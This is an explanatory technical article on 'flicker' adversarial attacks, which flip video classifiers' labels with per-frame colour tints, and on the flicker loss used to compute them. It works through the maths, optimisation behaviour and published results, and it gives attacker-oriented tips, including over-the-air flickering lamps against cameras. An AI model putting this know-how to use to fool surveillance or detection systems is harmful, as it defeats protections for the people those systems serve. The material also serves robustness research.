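# Flicker attacks and the flicker loss: flipping a classifier's top label in video, images and physical scenes

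## How a classifier picks a label and what an attacker can change

A flicker attack makes a video classifier mislabel a clip by adding a slight tint to each whole frame and changing the tint from frame to frame. The flicker loss is the mathematical objective first written to compute such tints. Minimising it lowers the probability of the correct label and raises that of its closest rival, until the rival leads by a chosen amount. Naeh, Pony and Mannor, of the Technion in Haifa and the Israeli defence company Rafael, introduced both in *Patternless Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Networks* (2020). The version published at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2021 is titled *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* and lists Pony first, so later papers cite it as Pony and colleagues.

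Flicker attacks and the flicker loss are easy to confuse because they share a name, but each can be used without the other. Knowing how a classifier picks a label helps explain why.

### From scores to a label

A classifier takes an input and returns one number for each class it knows. In a neural network, the last layer produces raw scores, or logits, which can be any size, positive or negative. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all:

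$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and $p_i$ is its probability. The probabilities add up to 1. The classifier outputs the most probable class, called the top label. The second most probable class is the runner-up.

Suppose a toy model sorts videos into four actions, and we give it a video of someone ironing a shirt. The left half of this table shows its output on the clean video, and the right half shows its output after an attacker has tampered with the video.

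| Action | Logit, clean | Probability, clean | Logit, attacked | Probability, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ironing | 4.0 | 0.70 | 3.4 | 0.43 |
| Drawing | 3.0 | 0.26 | 3.6 | 0.52 |
| Juggling balls | 1.0 | 0.03 | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| Skydiving | 0.0 | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.01 |

On the clean video, "ironing" leads by 0.44. An attacker can put "drawing" on top by moving two logits by 0.6 each, without driving the probability of "ironing" close to zero. A system that reports only the top label will then report "drawing" and won't show that the two labels were close.

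Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all four leaves the probabilities unchanged. The ratio between two probabilities is $e$ to the power of the gap between their logits, so a gap of 1 always means a ratio of about 2.7. The *difference* between the two probabilities also depends on how much probability the other classes have. An attacker who wants the wrong class to lead by some margin therefore has to decide whether to measure that lead in logits or in probabilities.

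### Adversarial examples and their limits

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, and on purpose, so that a model gets it wrong. Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance*, trace the discovery to a 2014 report by Christian Szegedy and others, and they write the definition as two conditions. If $h$ is the model, $x$ the clean input, $y$ the model's answer on it and $\sigma$ the alteration (the perturbation), then

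$$h(x+\sigma) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|\sigma\|_p < \eta$$

The first condition says that the answer changes, and the second that the perturbation stays under a size limit $\eta$.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier picks any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong label chosen in advance. In the toy example, an untargeted attacker only has to close the one-point logit gap between "ironing" and "drawing", but an attacker targeting "skydiving" has to close a four-point gap. The runner-up matters so much for untargeted attacks because it is usually the wrong label that takes the smallest change to reach.

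The size of a change can be measured in several ways. A common measure, written $\ell_\infty$, is the largest change to any single colour value of any pixel. Colour values in an ordinary video file run from 0 to 255. In most of the experiments in *Adversarial Attacks on Black Box Video Classifiers*, Li, Aich and colleagues (2021) let their attack change each value by at most 10, roughly 4% of the range. Naeh and colleagues express the same kind of limit as a percentage and try 5, 10, 15 and 20% when they compare models, or about 13 to 51 steps out of 255. Even the lowest of these limits is looser than Li's usual one. But Li's attack can change neighbouring pixels in different directions, which a flicker pattern cannot do, so equal limits would not make the two attacks equally strong or equally visible.

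The fooling ratio, also called the attack success rate, is the share of attacked videos that the model misclassifies. Both groups first excluded videos that the model misclassified before the attack. Otherwise, the model's ordinary mistakes would have counted as successful attacks.

### What a video classifier reads

An image classifier takes as input a single grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. A video classifier takes a stack of these grids, one per frame, and usually has to name the action they show. Any single frame gives some evidence of the action, as when a swimming pool suggests swimming, but identifying some actions also requires the order of the frames. Carreira and Zisserman (2017) point out in *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?* that a model which processes frames one at a time and pools its predictions cannot distinguish opening a door from closing it.

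Carreira and Zisserman's own model, I3D, became the main target of the flicker attack. An image network slides small square filters across a picture, and each filter responds to a local pattern such as an edge. Carreira and Zisserman took a successful image network and "inflated" (the "I" in I3D) its square filters into cubes, so that each filter spans several consecutive frames as well as a patch of the picture. They set the initial weights by copying the trained image weights along the time axis and dividing by the number of copies, so a clip that repeats one photograph gets the same response as the photograph itself. Training on real videos then gives the filters different weights for different frames.

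The full I3D has two halves, one that takes colour frames as input and one that takes optical flow, a separately computed estimate of how each part of the picture moves. On the Kinetics test set, the colour half alone reached 71.1% accuracy and the two together reached 74.2%. Naeh and colleagues attacked the colour half on 90-frame clips, which last 3.6 seconds at 25 frames per second.

They later added three more networks from *A Closer Look at Spatiotemporal Convolutions for Action Recognition* (Tran, Wang and colleagues, 2017). All three are 18-layer ResNets, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input. They differ in how they handle time. The table compares them with a fourth network that processes frames separately and pools the results only at the end. Accuracy is for whole Kinetics videos, with clips of 16 frames as input.

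| Network | How it handles time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Frame by frame (f-R2D) | Ignores it until the final pooling | 60.5% |
| R3D | Filters span space and time in every layer | 64.2% |
| MC3 | Filters span time in the early layers only | 64.7% |
| R(2+1)D | Each spatial filter feeds a separate filter over time | 68.0% |

Using change over time helps by 4 to 8 points here. The network that ignores it still achieves most of the others' performance, so much of these models' ability to recognise actions must come from how single frames look. This makes any flicker result harder to interpret, because a flicker pattern alters both the colours of every frame and how colours change between frames, and a wrong label alone doesn't show which of the two caused it.

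The choice of videos bears on the same point. Three datasets recur in the experiments:

- Kinetics-400 covers 400 human actions, from playing instruments to shaking hands. Kay, Carreira and colleagues (2017), in *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset*, collected at least 400 clips of about ten seconds for each action, every clip from a different YouTube video.
- UCF-101 is smaller and older, with 13,320 videos of 101 actions such as biking or applying lipstick.
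- Jester contains 27 hand gestures that crowd workers recorded, among them sliding a hand to the left and zooming out with the full hand.

Li and colleagues chose UCF-101 for its coarse distinctions between classes and Jester for its fine ones. Jester gestures look much alike in a still frame, and motion distinguishes them.

### What the attacker knows

How an attacker finds a perturbation depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, they have full access, including to the parameters (the numbers the network learned in training). They can then define a loss, a number that falls as the attack gets closer to its goal, and compute its gradient. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to each input value would lower the loss, and how fast. The attacker changes the input slightly in those directions, recomputes the gradient, and repeats, often hundreds of times.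 Training a network works the same way, except that it adjusts the parameters instead of the input.

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes a black-box attacker, who cannot see inside the model and can only query it for probabilities or labels. Probabilities are much more informative than labels because they show whether a small change has helped even when the label stays the same. In a score-based attack, the attacker tries slightly different inputs, compares the returned probabilities, and estimates the gradient from the differences. Each estimate takes multiple queries, and videos need especially many because they contain so many values to vary.

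An attacker can also target a black box with few or no queries by building a perturbation against a model they own and hoping it works on the target. Perturbations often do carry over, a property researchers call transfer. Incompatible inputs can limit this in practice. Naeh and colleagues did not test transfer between I3D and their three ResNets because I3D takes 90 frames and the ResNets take 16 smaller ones.

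While transfer concerns a change of model, a universal perturbation has to work when the input changes. *Breaking Temporal Consistency* (2023), a paper on video attacks, describes it as a single perturbation that can mislead models on entire datasets. The attacker optimises it over many videos at once, then applies it unchanged to videos not used to make it. An attacker who wants to fool a live camera almost has to use this approach, because there is no time to compute a new perturbation as the scene happens.

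When the target is a live camera, the attacker may be unable to alter the video file, so an over-the-air attack changes the filmed scene instead. Nguyen and colleagues warn that real cameras tend to wash out the faint patterns of digital attacks, and that printing loses fine detail. The physical alternatives they list include printed T-shirts, posters and glasses, as well as a flickering LED that misleads action recognition, which is the smart bulb in the CVPR version. A tint that is uniform across the frame has no fine detail to lose, but it is still limited by the camera's colour response and by how fast the lamp can change.

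### The flicker pattern and the flicker loss

An attacker makes at least two choices: which changes to allow and what to optimise them for. The word "flicker" is used for both, since the flicker pattern is a type of allowed change and the flicker loss is an objective to optimise.

A flicker pattern consists of one red, one green and one blue offset for each frame, added to every pixel in that frame. A 90-frame clip therefore has 270 offsets, whereas an attacker who could change each pixel separately would have about 13.5 million values to adjust at I3D's usual frame size of 224 by 224 pixels. But because each offset applies to every pixel in its frame, its gradient is the sum of those pixels' gradients, and many weak effects in the same direction can add up to a strong one. If viewers notice the pattern, it looks like a change in the room's lighting or a camera correcting its exposure.

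The inputs to the flicker loss are the probability of the true class, the highest probability among the other classes, and the margin by which the attacker wants the second to exceed the first. The loss does not depend on how the perturbation was made or on whether the input is a video, so it would work just as well on the four-action table above.

The name "flicker loss" comes from Li and colleagues, who borrowed the loss in 2021 as the objective for a score-based black-box attack. In their supplement, they use the name, cite Pony and colleagues for the details, and define the loss on the two most likely labels. Naeh and colleagues never used the name. Their first version has the heading "Improved Adversarial loss function", and the later one changes "Improved" to "Modified" and credits an earlier loss by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner.

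The loss is named after the attack it came from, but the name is a little misleading because Li's attack doesn't flicker. It adds noise that varies from pixel to pixel and moves or changes size from frame to frame. An attacker can also use a flicker pattern to pursue any objective, and researchers have aimed flickering light at video compression. When a paper reports success with "flicker", the word could refer to the tint or the formula, so that is the first thing to check.

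## The flicker loss and its margin

Write $p_{\text{true}}$ for the probability of the true class, $p_{\text{run}}$ for the highest probability among the wrong classes, and $m$ for the margin. The flicker loss starts from the quantity

$$k = p_{\text{true}} - p_{\text{run}} + m$$

which measures how far the attack still has to go. When the two classes tie, $k$ equals $m$. When the wrong class leads by exactly $m$, $k$ is zero. The loss is

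$$L = \max\left(0,\ \min\left(\frac{k^2}{m},\ k\right)\right)$$

Naeh and colleagues designed the flicker loss because they found the usual losses too crude to converge smoothly. They wanted the true class to end up slightly below the winning wrong class, with its probability still well above zero, because pushing it lower would require more tint. Once the wrong class leads by this small margin, the optimiser can focus on making the tint harder to see.

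### Three regions

The inner minimum picks the smaller of $k^2/m$ and $k$. For positive $k$, the ratio of the first to the second is $k/m$, so the squared term is smaller whenever $k$ is below $m$. This gives the loss three regions:

- While the true class leads, $k$ is larger than $m$ and the loss is simply $k$, a straight line.
- Between the flip (the moment the two classes tie) and the full margin, $k$ lies between $m$ and 0 and the loss is $k^2/m$, a parabola.
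- Once the wrong class leads by more than $m$, $k$ is negative and the outer maximum sets the loss to 0.

*Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, by Pony, Naeh and Mannor, works through an example in which the margin $m$ is 0.05, or five percentage points. Four pairs of probabilities show the loss at successive stages of such an attack.

| True class | Best wrong class | $k$ | $k^2/m$ | Loss | Where the attack stands |
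|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 7.2 | 0.60 | Before the flip |
| 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | At the flip |
| 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.008 | Inside the margin |
| 0.38 | 0.44 | −0.01 | 0.002 | 0 | Past the margin |

The second row corrects the first version of the paper, in which Naeh and colleagues wrote that the loss is zero when the top label changes. The later supplement gives the value there as $m$, which matches the formula. If the loss were zero at the flip, minimizing it would not build up the new label's lead.

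### Before the flip

In the linear region, the loss is $p_{\text{true}} - p_{\text{run}}$ plus a constant. The constant has no gradient, so $m$ does not affect the direction or size of the attacker's changes to the input. An attacker who follows exact gradients and stops at the first wrong label would take the same steps with a margin of 0.01 as with one of 0.30.

The wrong class that the loss raises can also change during optimisation, because the formula takes the maximum over the wrong classes again at every step. In the toy example of the ironing video, the optimiser starts by lowering "ironing" and raising "drawing", the runner-up. But a tint moves all four logits at once. If some combination of colours raises "juggling balls" faster than "drawing" and moves it into second place, the optimiser starts raising "juggling balls" instead, and the video may end up with that label.

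This means the attacker doesn't have to guess which wrong label is easiest to reach. The loss is also greedy, because it has no term that singles out a wrong class until that class reaches second place. A class in tenth place might need the smallest tint and still be overlooked. When a different wrong class moves into second place, the gradient can change direction abruptly, because the optimiser is now raising that class instead.

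Before the flip, the two-label definition that Li and colleagues use is the same as taking the most probable wrong class. After the flip, the true class may itself rank second. If the code still subtracts the second-ranked probability from that of the true class, the difference is then zero and the loss stays at $m$ with no gradient. To avoid this, the maximum has to be taken over the probabilities of every class except the true one.

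### How smooth the loss is

Pony and colleagues say that their modification "smoothly reaches the adversarial goal only to the desired extent". Differentiating the loss with respect to $k$ shows where this is true:

$$\frac{dL}{dk} = \begin{cases} 1 & k > m \\ 2k/m & 0 < k < m \\ 0 & k < 0 \end{cases}$$

The claim holds at the far end of the margin, because the slope shrinks steadily as the lead grows and reaches zero when the lead reaches $m$. A plain hinge, $\max(0, k)$, would keep a slope of 1 until the lead reached $m$, then drop abruptly to 0. The sudden change is a nuisance for an optimiser with momentum, which keeps moving in its old direction for a few steps after the gradient changes.

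The loss is continuous where the top label flips, but its slope jumps from 1 to 2. The slope stays steeper than it was before the flip until the wrong class leads by half the margin (0.025 when $m$ is 0.05). Pony and colleagues describe the quadratic term as relaxing steep gradients, which is true only in the second half of the margin.

The jump comes from taking the minimum of a line and a parabola that both start from zero. A parabola $k^2/a$ meets the line $k$ at $k = a$, and its slope there is always 2, so no choice of $a$ removes the jump. Lowering the line does:

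$$L_{\text{smooth}} = \begin{cases} k - m/2 & k > m \\ k^2/(2m) & 0 \le k \le m \\ 0 & k < 0 \end{cases}$$

Both pieces equal $m/2$ at the flip, and both have a slope of 1 there. For the four pairs in the table, this version gives losses of 0.575, 0.025, 0.004 and 0. The Huber loss, long used in statistics, joins a parabola to a line in the same way.

The jump probably does little harm. Pony and colleagues use the Adam optimiser, which divides each step by a running estimate of the size of recent gradients, so it partly dampens a sudden doubling. Their supplement plots several runs on a single video, and these converge. But all of them include the quadratic term, so they can't show how much worse a plain hinge with the same margin would have done.

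### Where the lead settles

The attacker minimises the flicker loss plus $\lambda$ times a penalty on the size and unsteadiness of the tint. After the top label flips, weakening the tint lowers the penalty but raises the loss, because it shrinks the wrong class's lead.

Suppose that each extra unit of lead costs $r$ units of weighted penalty. The optimiser comes to rest where the cost of more lead equals the benefit:

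$$\frac{2k}{m} = r \quad\Rightarrow\quad k = \frac{rm}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{lead} = m\left(1 - \frac{r}{2}\right)$$

The final lead falls slightly short of $m$ for any positive $r$. With $m = 0.05$ and $r = 0.1$, the lead is 0.0475. The optimization cannot settle past the margin, because the loss is flat there and only the penalty has a gradient.

The smoother variant has half the slope inside the margin, so its shortfall is twice as large and the same numbers give a lead of 0.045. The jump in slope at the flip therefore keeps the lead closer to the chosen value. A plain hinge would in theory settle at exactly 0.05 as long as $r$ is below 1. But its slope is 1 on one side of that point and 0 on the other, so an optimiser taking finite steps would keep crossing it. If $r$ is above 1 before the flip, the penalty outweighs the loss and the label may never change.

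In Naeh and colleagues' set-up, $r$ is probably tiny. They scale colour values from −1 to 1, so a tint of 1% of the range is an offset of 0.02, and its square is 0.0004. If the penalty averages these squares over a clip's 270 offsets, it totals roughly a thousandth, while the loss has to fall by several tenths. A shortfall that small would not be visible on a graph, which is consistent with the recorded run, where the lead settles at 0.05.

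A small lead keeps the tint faint but is easy to undo. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a survey, notes that when an attack has no margin, the slightest further change to the input can bring back the right answer. A lead of 0.05 is enough if the attacker controls the exact file the model will receive. If someone re-encodes the file, or if the input reaches the model through a camera, a larger $m$ is safer but will usually need a stronger tint.

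### The Carlini–Wagner loss

The idea of stopping once the wrong class has a chosen lead is older than the flicker attack. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, used it to find the smallest change that gives an image a chosen wrong label. Their loss works on logits. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a software library of attacks and defences, gives the untargeted form as

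$$L_{\text{CW}} = \max\left(z_{\text{true}} - \max_{i \neq \text{true}} z_i + \kappa,\ 0\right)$$

where $\kappa$ (kappa) is the lead that the wrong class must have, in logits. Replacing the logits with probabilities and $\kappa$ with $m$ turns this into $\max(0, k)$. The flicker loss then replaces the last stretch of the line with a parabola. These are the only two changes.

Carlini and Wagner had already compared seven objectives, one of which is the gap between two probabilities with no margin. Li and colleagues list the untargeted version, $\max(0, p_{\text{true}} - p_{\text{run}})$, in their supplement as a loss based on Carlini and Wagner's. A "CW loss" in a video paper may therefore use either logits or probabilities. Before the flip, the probability version has the same gradient as the flicker loss. Unlike the flicker loss, it is already zero at the tie, so a size penalty would hold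 the attack on the border between success and failure. Naeh and colleagues report convergence trouble at that border and say that the quadratic term fixed it.

Li and colleagues also list $-\log(1 - p_{\text{true}})$, which depends on the true class alone. The four losses compare as follows.

| Loss | Formula | Gradient when the model is very confident | Where it stops pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
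| Flicker loss | $\max(0, \min(k^2/m, k))$ | Close to zero | At a lead of $m$ in probability |
| Probability gap without a margin | $\max(0, p_{\text{true}} - p_{\text{run}})$ | Close to zero | At the tie |
| Carlini–Wagner loss | $\max(0, z_{\text{true}} - z_{\text{run}} + \kappa)$ | Constant | At a lead of $\kappa$ in logits |
| Log loss on the true class | $-\log(1 - p_{\text{true}})$ | Nearly constant | Never |

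### Why a confident model gives weak gradients

The third column of the table follows from the derivative of softmax. Raising a class's logit raises its own probability and lowers all the others:

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_i} = p_i(1 - p_i), \qquad \frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_j} = -p_i p_j \quad (j \neq i)$$

Write $d$ for the true class's lead, $p_{\text{true}} - p_{\text{run}}$. Subtracting one derivative from the other gives

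$$\frac{\partial d}{\partial z_{\text{true}}} = p_{\text{true}}(1 - d), \qquad \frac{\partial d}{\partial z_{\text{run}}} = -p_{\text{run}}(1 + d), \qquad \frac{\partial d}{\partial z_j} = -p_j d$$

where $j$ stands for any other class. On the clean ironing video these come to 0.39 for "ironing" and −0.37 for "drawing", which is plenty to work with. But if the model is nearly certain, $d$ is close to 1 and $p_{\text{run}}$ is close to 0, so all three expressions are close to zero. With only two classes, the slope of the probability gap with respect to the logit gap is $2\,p_{\text{true}}\,p_{\text{run}}$, and it shrinks quickly:

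| Logit gap | Probability of true class | Slope of probability gap | Slope of logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.013 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00009 | 1 |

Once the gap is large, each extra unit of gap divides the slope by about 2.7. The same is true of the flicker loss, because its slope with respect to $k$ is 1 before the flip. The quadratic term doesn't offset this, because it applies only after the flip.

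Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from a clean image to its adversarial version, for 1,000 test images from each of two datasets, and found that the target's logit changed almost linearly. Its probability must then follow an S-shaped curve, flat at first and steep later, which makes it hard to balance the loss against a size penalty. A weight on the loss that is large enough to start the attack on the flat part is far too large on the steep part, where the optimiser makes whatever change lowers the loss fastest, with little regard to its size. One of their probability objectives needed an average weight of a million.

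Adam's rescaling only partly solves this. It makes up for gradients that are small overall, but it can't restore the balance between the loss and the penalty because it rescales their sum. When Carlini and Wagner used Adam on handwritten digits, minimizing the probability gap produced a randomly chosen target label in only 44 to 74% of attempts, depending on how they kept pixel values in range. Minimizing the logit gap succeeded in every attempt.

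In extreme cases the gradient rounds to zero. Defensive distillation, a defence that Carlini and Wagner attacked, trains a network with its logits divided by a constant, then removes the division when the network is in use. With a constant of 100, the average summed size of the logits grew from 5.8 to 482. The wrong classes' probabilities, and the gradients with them, then usually rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Attacks that relied on softmax outputs failed, but Carlini and Wagner's logit attacks succeeded on every image. Multiplying all logits by 100 doesn't change which class is on top or how large a tint it takes to change it. So if the flicker loss fails on a very confident video model, the attacker should check for vanished gradients before concluding that the model resists tints. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020)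 similarly warns about objectives that use softmax outputs or cross-entropy (the logarithmic loss normally used to train classifiers), and recommends logits.

None of this would have shown up in the run that Pony and colleagues plot, because its true class starts at a probability of around 0.7, where the gradients are healthy.

Another side effect of using probabilities is that the loss can fall without the flip getting closer. The derivative for the other classes, $-p_j d$, is negative before the flip, so raising the logit of any third class lowers the loss. Suppose that a tint raises many unrelated classes and halves the probabilities of the true class and the runner-up, from 0.70 and 0.15 to 0.35 and 0.075. With $m = 0.05$, $k$ drops from 0.60 to 0.325, but the true class is still 4.7 times as likely as the runner-up, and the logit gap between them hasn't changed. Kinetics has 400 classes,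 so many of them can take up probability in this way. The tint may still help if one of the rising classes becomes the new runner-up.

### Logarithms as a way out

The log loss on the true class also starts from a probability, yet its gradient survives on a confident model:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_{\text{true}}}\bigl[-\log(1 - p_{\text{true}})\bigr] = \frac{p_{\text{true}}(1 - p_{\text{true}})}{1 - p_{\text{true}}} = p_{\text{true}}$$

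The small factor cancels, and what remains is close to 1 when the model is nearly certain. So the weak gradients come from subtracting two probabilities without first taking logarithms. (The program should still compute the log loss from logits where it can. If $p_{\text{true}}$ rounds to exactly 1, the logarithm is infinite.)

This loss has no stopping point. When the true class has fallen to 0.40 and another class already leads, the gradient is still 0.40, and it vanishes only as the probability approaches zero. A size penalty eventually stops the process, but the attacker then controls the final lead only indirectly, through the penalty's weight. The flicker loss was built to avoid this disadvantage, which matters for an attack that is supposed to be hard to see.

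An attacker who wants both strong gradients and a stopping point can use the logit gap, even if the model returns only probabilities. They only have to take the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{true}}}{p_{\text{run}}} = z_{\text{true}} - z_{\text{run}}$$

This works as long as the model doesn't round its output too coarsely.

### Setting a margin in logits

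Pony and colleagues acknowledge that logits are sometimes the better choice. Their advice is to compute the loss on logits but to keep the margin in probability, converting it afresh at each iteration, because a margin in logits is less intuitive. They don't give the conversion, but it follows from softmax. If $S$ is the sum of the two classes' probabilities and the wrong class leads by $\kappa$ in logits, then

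$$\text{lead in probability} = S \tanh\left(\frac{\kappa}{2}\right)$$

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, roughly equal to its input when the input is small. To get a lead of $m$, the attacker sets $\kappa = 2\,\text{artanh}(m/S)$, where artanh is the inverse function.

*Explainability and Adversarial Robustness for RNNs* (2019) gives a two-class example in which attackers disguise malicious network traffic as harmless. Network delays would disturb the attackers' packet timing, so the attack included a safety margin of 0.2 in logits. That corresponds to 55% confidence in "harmless" against 45% in "attack", a lead of 0.10. With two classes $S$ is always 1, so one conversion is enough.

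With 400 classes, $S$ varies. If the two leading classes share 0.84 of the probability, as they do at the flip in the worked example, a lead of 0.05 corresponds to a logit gap of 0.12. If they share only 0.20 because the model is unsure, the same lead corresponds to a gap of 0.51. A fixed $\kappa$ would therefore require different leads on different videos, which is presumably why Pony and colleagues call for a new conversion each time. A fixed $m$ would instead require different logit gaps. Because the logit gap measures how much the model's scores have to change to undo the attack, a lead of 0.05 is much easier to undo when two classes dominate than when the probability is spread thin.

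### Aiming for a particular label

For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces the true class with the best class other than the target:

$$k = \max_{i \neq \text{target}} p_i - p_{\text{target}} + m$$

The rest of the formula stays the same, but the class to beat can now change during the attack. An attacker who wants the ironing video to be classified as "skydiving" starts by lowering the score for "ironing". If "drawing" then has the highest score, the loss switches to lowering that instead.

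This version starts slowly. The target, "skydiving", has a probability of about 0.01, so the softmax derivatives give a gradient of only −0.02 on its logit, compared with 0.22 on the logit for "ironing". The optimiser therefore begins mostly by pushing "ironing" down, which is as likely to help "drawing" as the target. Cross-entropy on the target, $-\log p_{\text{target}}$, has a gradient of about −0.99 on the target's logit at the same point.

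Naeh and colleagues switched to cross-entropy when they wanted one flicker pattern to give many videos the same wrong label, because they considered a margin of five percentage points largely irrelevant across a batch of videos with very different probabilities. Li and colleagues also use cross-entropy for their targeted attacks and keep the flicker loss for untargeted ones.

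## Fooling one video with a colour shift in each frame

Many different flicker patterns can put a wrong label 0.05 ahead on the same video. The flicker loss is zero for all of them, however strong the tint, so an attacker who wants a faint tint has to add penalties. Pony and colleagues penalise the size of the offsets and how abruptly they change. They compute a separate pattern for each video.

### The full objective

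Write $\delta_{t,c}$ for the offset that the pattern adds to colour channel $c$ (red, green or blue) in frame $t$, and $T$ for the number of frames. The attacker looks for the pattern that minimises

$$L + \lambda\,(\beta_1 D_1 + \beta_2 D_2)$$

where $L$ is the flicker loss on the tinted video and $\lambda$, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are weights. The first penalty is the average squared offset:

$$D_1 = \frac{1}{3T}\sum_{t,c} \delta_{t,c}^2$$

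The second penalty measures change over time:

$$D_2 = \frac{1}{3T}\sum_{t,c}\Bigl[(\delta_{t+1,c}-\delta_{t,c})^2 + (\delta_{t+1,c}-2\delta_{t,c}+\delta_{t-1,c})^2\Bigr]$$

The first squared term in $D_2$ measures the change in colour offset from one frame to the next, which Pony and colleagues equate with visible flickering. The second measures the change in that change, so it is zero while an offset climbs steadily and large when it spikes. Both terms also compare the last frame with the first, so the pattern can repeat without a jump where it restarts. The attacker clips any pixel value that the tint would push out of the valid range.

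If an offset alternates between +1 and −1 at every frame, its average square, $D_1$, is 1. $D_2$ is 20, with 4 from the first differences and 16 from the second differences. Holding each value for two frames leaves $D_1$ at 1 and cuts $D_2$ to 6. If the offset instead follows one cycle of a smooth wave over all 90 frames, with the same average square, $D_2$ is about 0.005. The weights that Pony and colleagues normally use ($\lambda = 1$, $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 0.5$) therefore penalise fast alternation heavily and slow drift very little.

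They report thickness and roughness as averages of absolute values, given as percentages of the pixel range, but the penalties they minimise average squares. Squaring penalises one large offset more than several small ones with the same total.

### One attack from start to finish

In their supplement, Pony and colleagues plot an attack on a single video with a margin of 0.05. The pattern's thickness and roughness both rise at first, and at iteration 40 a wrong class overtakes the true one. The pattern starts to shrink shortly afterwards. They attribute the delay to the momentum of the Adam optimiser and to gradients that remain after the flip. By iteration 600, the wrong class's lead has settled at 0.05, and the tint is fainter and smoother.

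The pattern can shrink so much without losing the wrong label probably because much of the tint present at the flip contributes little to that label. The penalties can then remove this tint with little effect. Adam rescales the gradient of each offset separately, so offsets that barely affect the label grow almost as fast as the ones that matter. Each step is about the size of the learning rate, which is 0.001 on a colour scale from −1 to 1, or 0.05% of the range. Most offsets could therefore reach at most about 2% in 40 iterations.

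Removing the colour shift takes far longer than adding it. Adam divides its steps by a running estimate of gradient size, which at the usual settings reaches back about a thousand iterations. The large gradients from before the flip may therefore have slowed the penalties' effect for most of the run.

Pony and colleagues also attacked one video repeatedly, each time moving another 0.1 of the weight from $D_1$ to $D_2$. All the runs followed the same path until the top label flipped, because the penalties were tiny compared with the loss. The runs then separated, and each ended at a different combination of thickness and roughness.

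### Why the loss has to switch off

Doubling a 1% tint that drifts moderately fast adds roughly 0.001 to the weighted penalty. Suppose it would also lower the true class's probability by another 0.01. Under a loss that keeps rewarding drops in that probability, such as the log loss on the true class, this gain outweighs the added penalty, so the optimiser would go on strengthening the tint long after the label had changed.

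The flicker loss offers no such bargain past the margin, so even a tiny penalty can then thin the tint.

Pony and colleagues could leave $\lambda$ at 1 for every video because their loss switches off. With a loss that never did, the right $\lambda$ would depend on how easily each video's label flips. If $\lambda$ were too high, the label would never flip, and if it were too low, the tint would stay thick.

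### Results on hundreds of videos

Pony and colleagues ran this attack on hundreds of randomly chosen videos from the Kinetics validation set. The table gives averages, with standard deviations after the ± sign.

| Model | Frames | Free offsets | Fooling ratio | Thickness | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 90 | 270 | 100% | 1.0 ± 0.5% | 0.83 ± 0.4% |
| R(2+1)D | 16 | 48 | 93.0% | 2.4 ± 1.9% | 2.1 ± 2.0% |

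On I3D, the 270 offsets changed the label of every video. The average offset was 2.5 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

The 1.0% is more informative than the 100%, because only the clipping range limits the tint in this experiment. An attacker who used all of that range could turn every frame of every video white, and the model would then give every video the same label. Pony and colleagues found how little tint it takes to change I3D's label when the attacker knows the model, has the exact clip and will accept any wrong label.

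They left out videos that the model already misclassified, and also "over-fitted entries", which they don't define. If the over-fitted entries are videos on which the model is nearly certain, leaving them out would make the attack easier, because the flicker loss has weak gradients on such videos. The second exclusion probably made little difference, since an earlier version of the paper mentions only the first and also reports 100%.

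The attack on R(2+1)D failed on 7% of videos, which is odd because the tint had no cap, and Pony and colleagues don't explain why. The optimiser may have run out of iterations or met vanishing gradients. The standard deviation of the thickness is almost as large as the average, and thickness can't be negative, so some videos must have needed several times the typical tint. R(2+1)D's clips are also shorter and its frames smaller, so we can't conclude that its separate filters for space and time protect it.

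An ordinary video file stores only whole steps, so saving the attacked clip can move each offset by up to half a step, a fifth of the average I3D offset. The objective doesn't account for this rounding. Since the rounding could erase a lead of only 0.05, an attacker would do well to check the label again after saving the file.

### A thin pattern or a smooth one

To show the trade-off between the penalties, Pony and colleagues deliberately picked a clip that was hard to attack, from the "juggling balls" class. They attacked it once with only the size penalty and once with only the penalty on change. They repeat this with an easier clip in their supplement.

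The last column of the table is a rough translation of these figures into speed. If an offset swings as a smooth wave $f$ times per second in a video of 25 frames per second, then

$$\frac{\text{roughness}}{\text{thickness}} = 2\sin\left(\frac{\pi f}{25}\right)$$

Real patterns mix many speeds, so $f$ is only a summary.

| Clip | Penalty used | Thickness | Roughness | Equivalent speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
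| Juggling balls | Size | 2.97% | 4.84% | 7.6 swings per second |
| Juggling balls | Change | 7.45% | 2.20% | 1.2 swings per second |
| Easier clip | Size | 0.87% | 1.24% | 6.3 swings per second |
| Easier clip | Change | 1.66% | 0.60% | 1.4 swings per second |

The ratio of roughness to thickness is at most 2, which it reaches when every offset changes sign at every frame. The thin juggling pattern has a ratio of 1.63, fairly close to the fastest flicker possible in the video. The smooth pattern is 2.5 times as thick but changes less than half as much from frame to frame.

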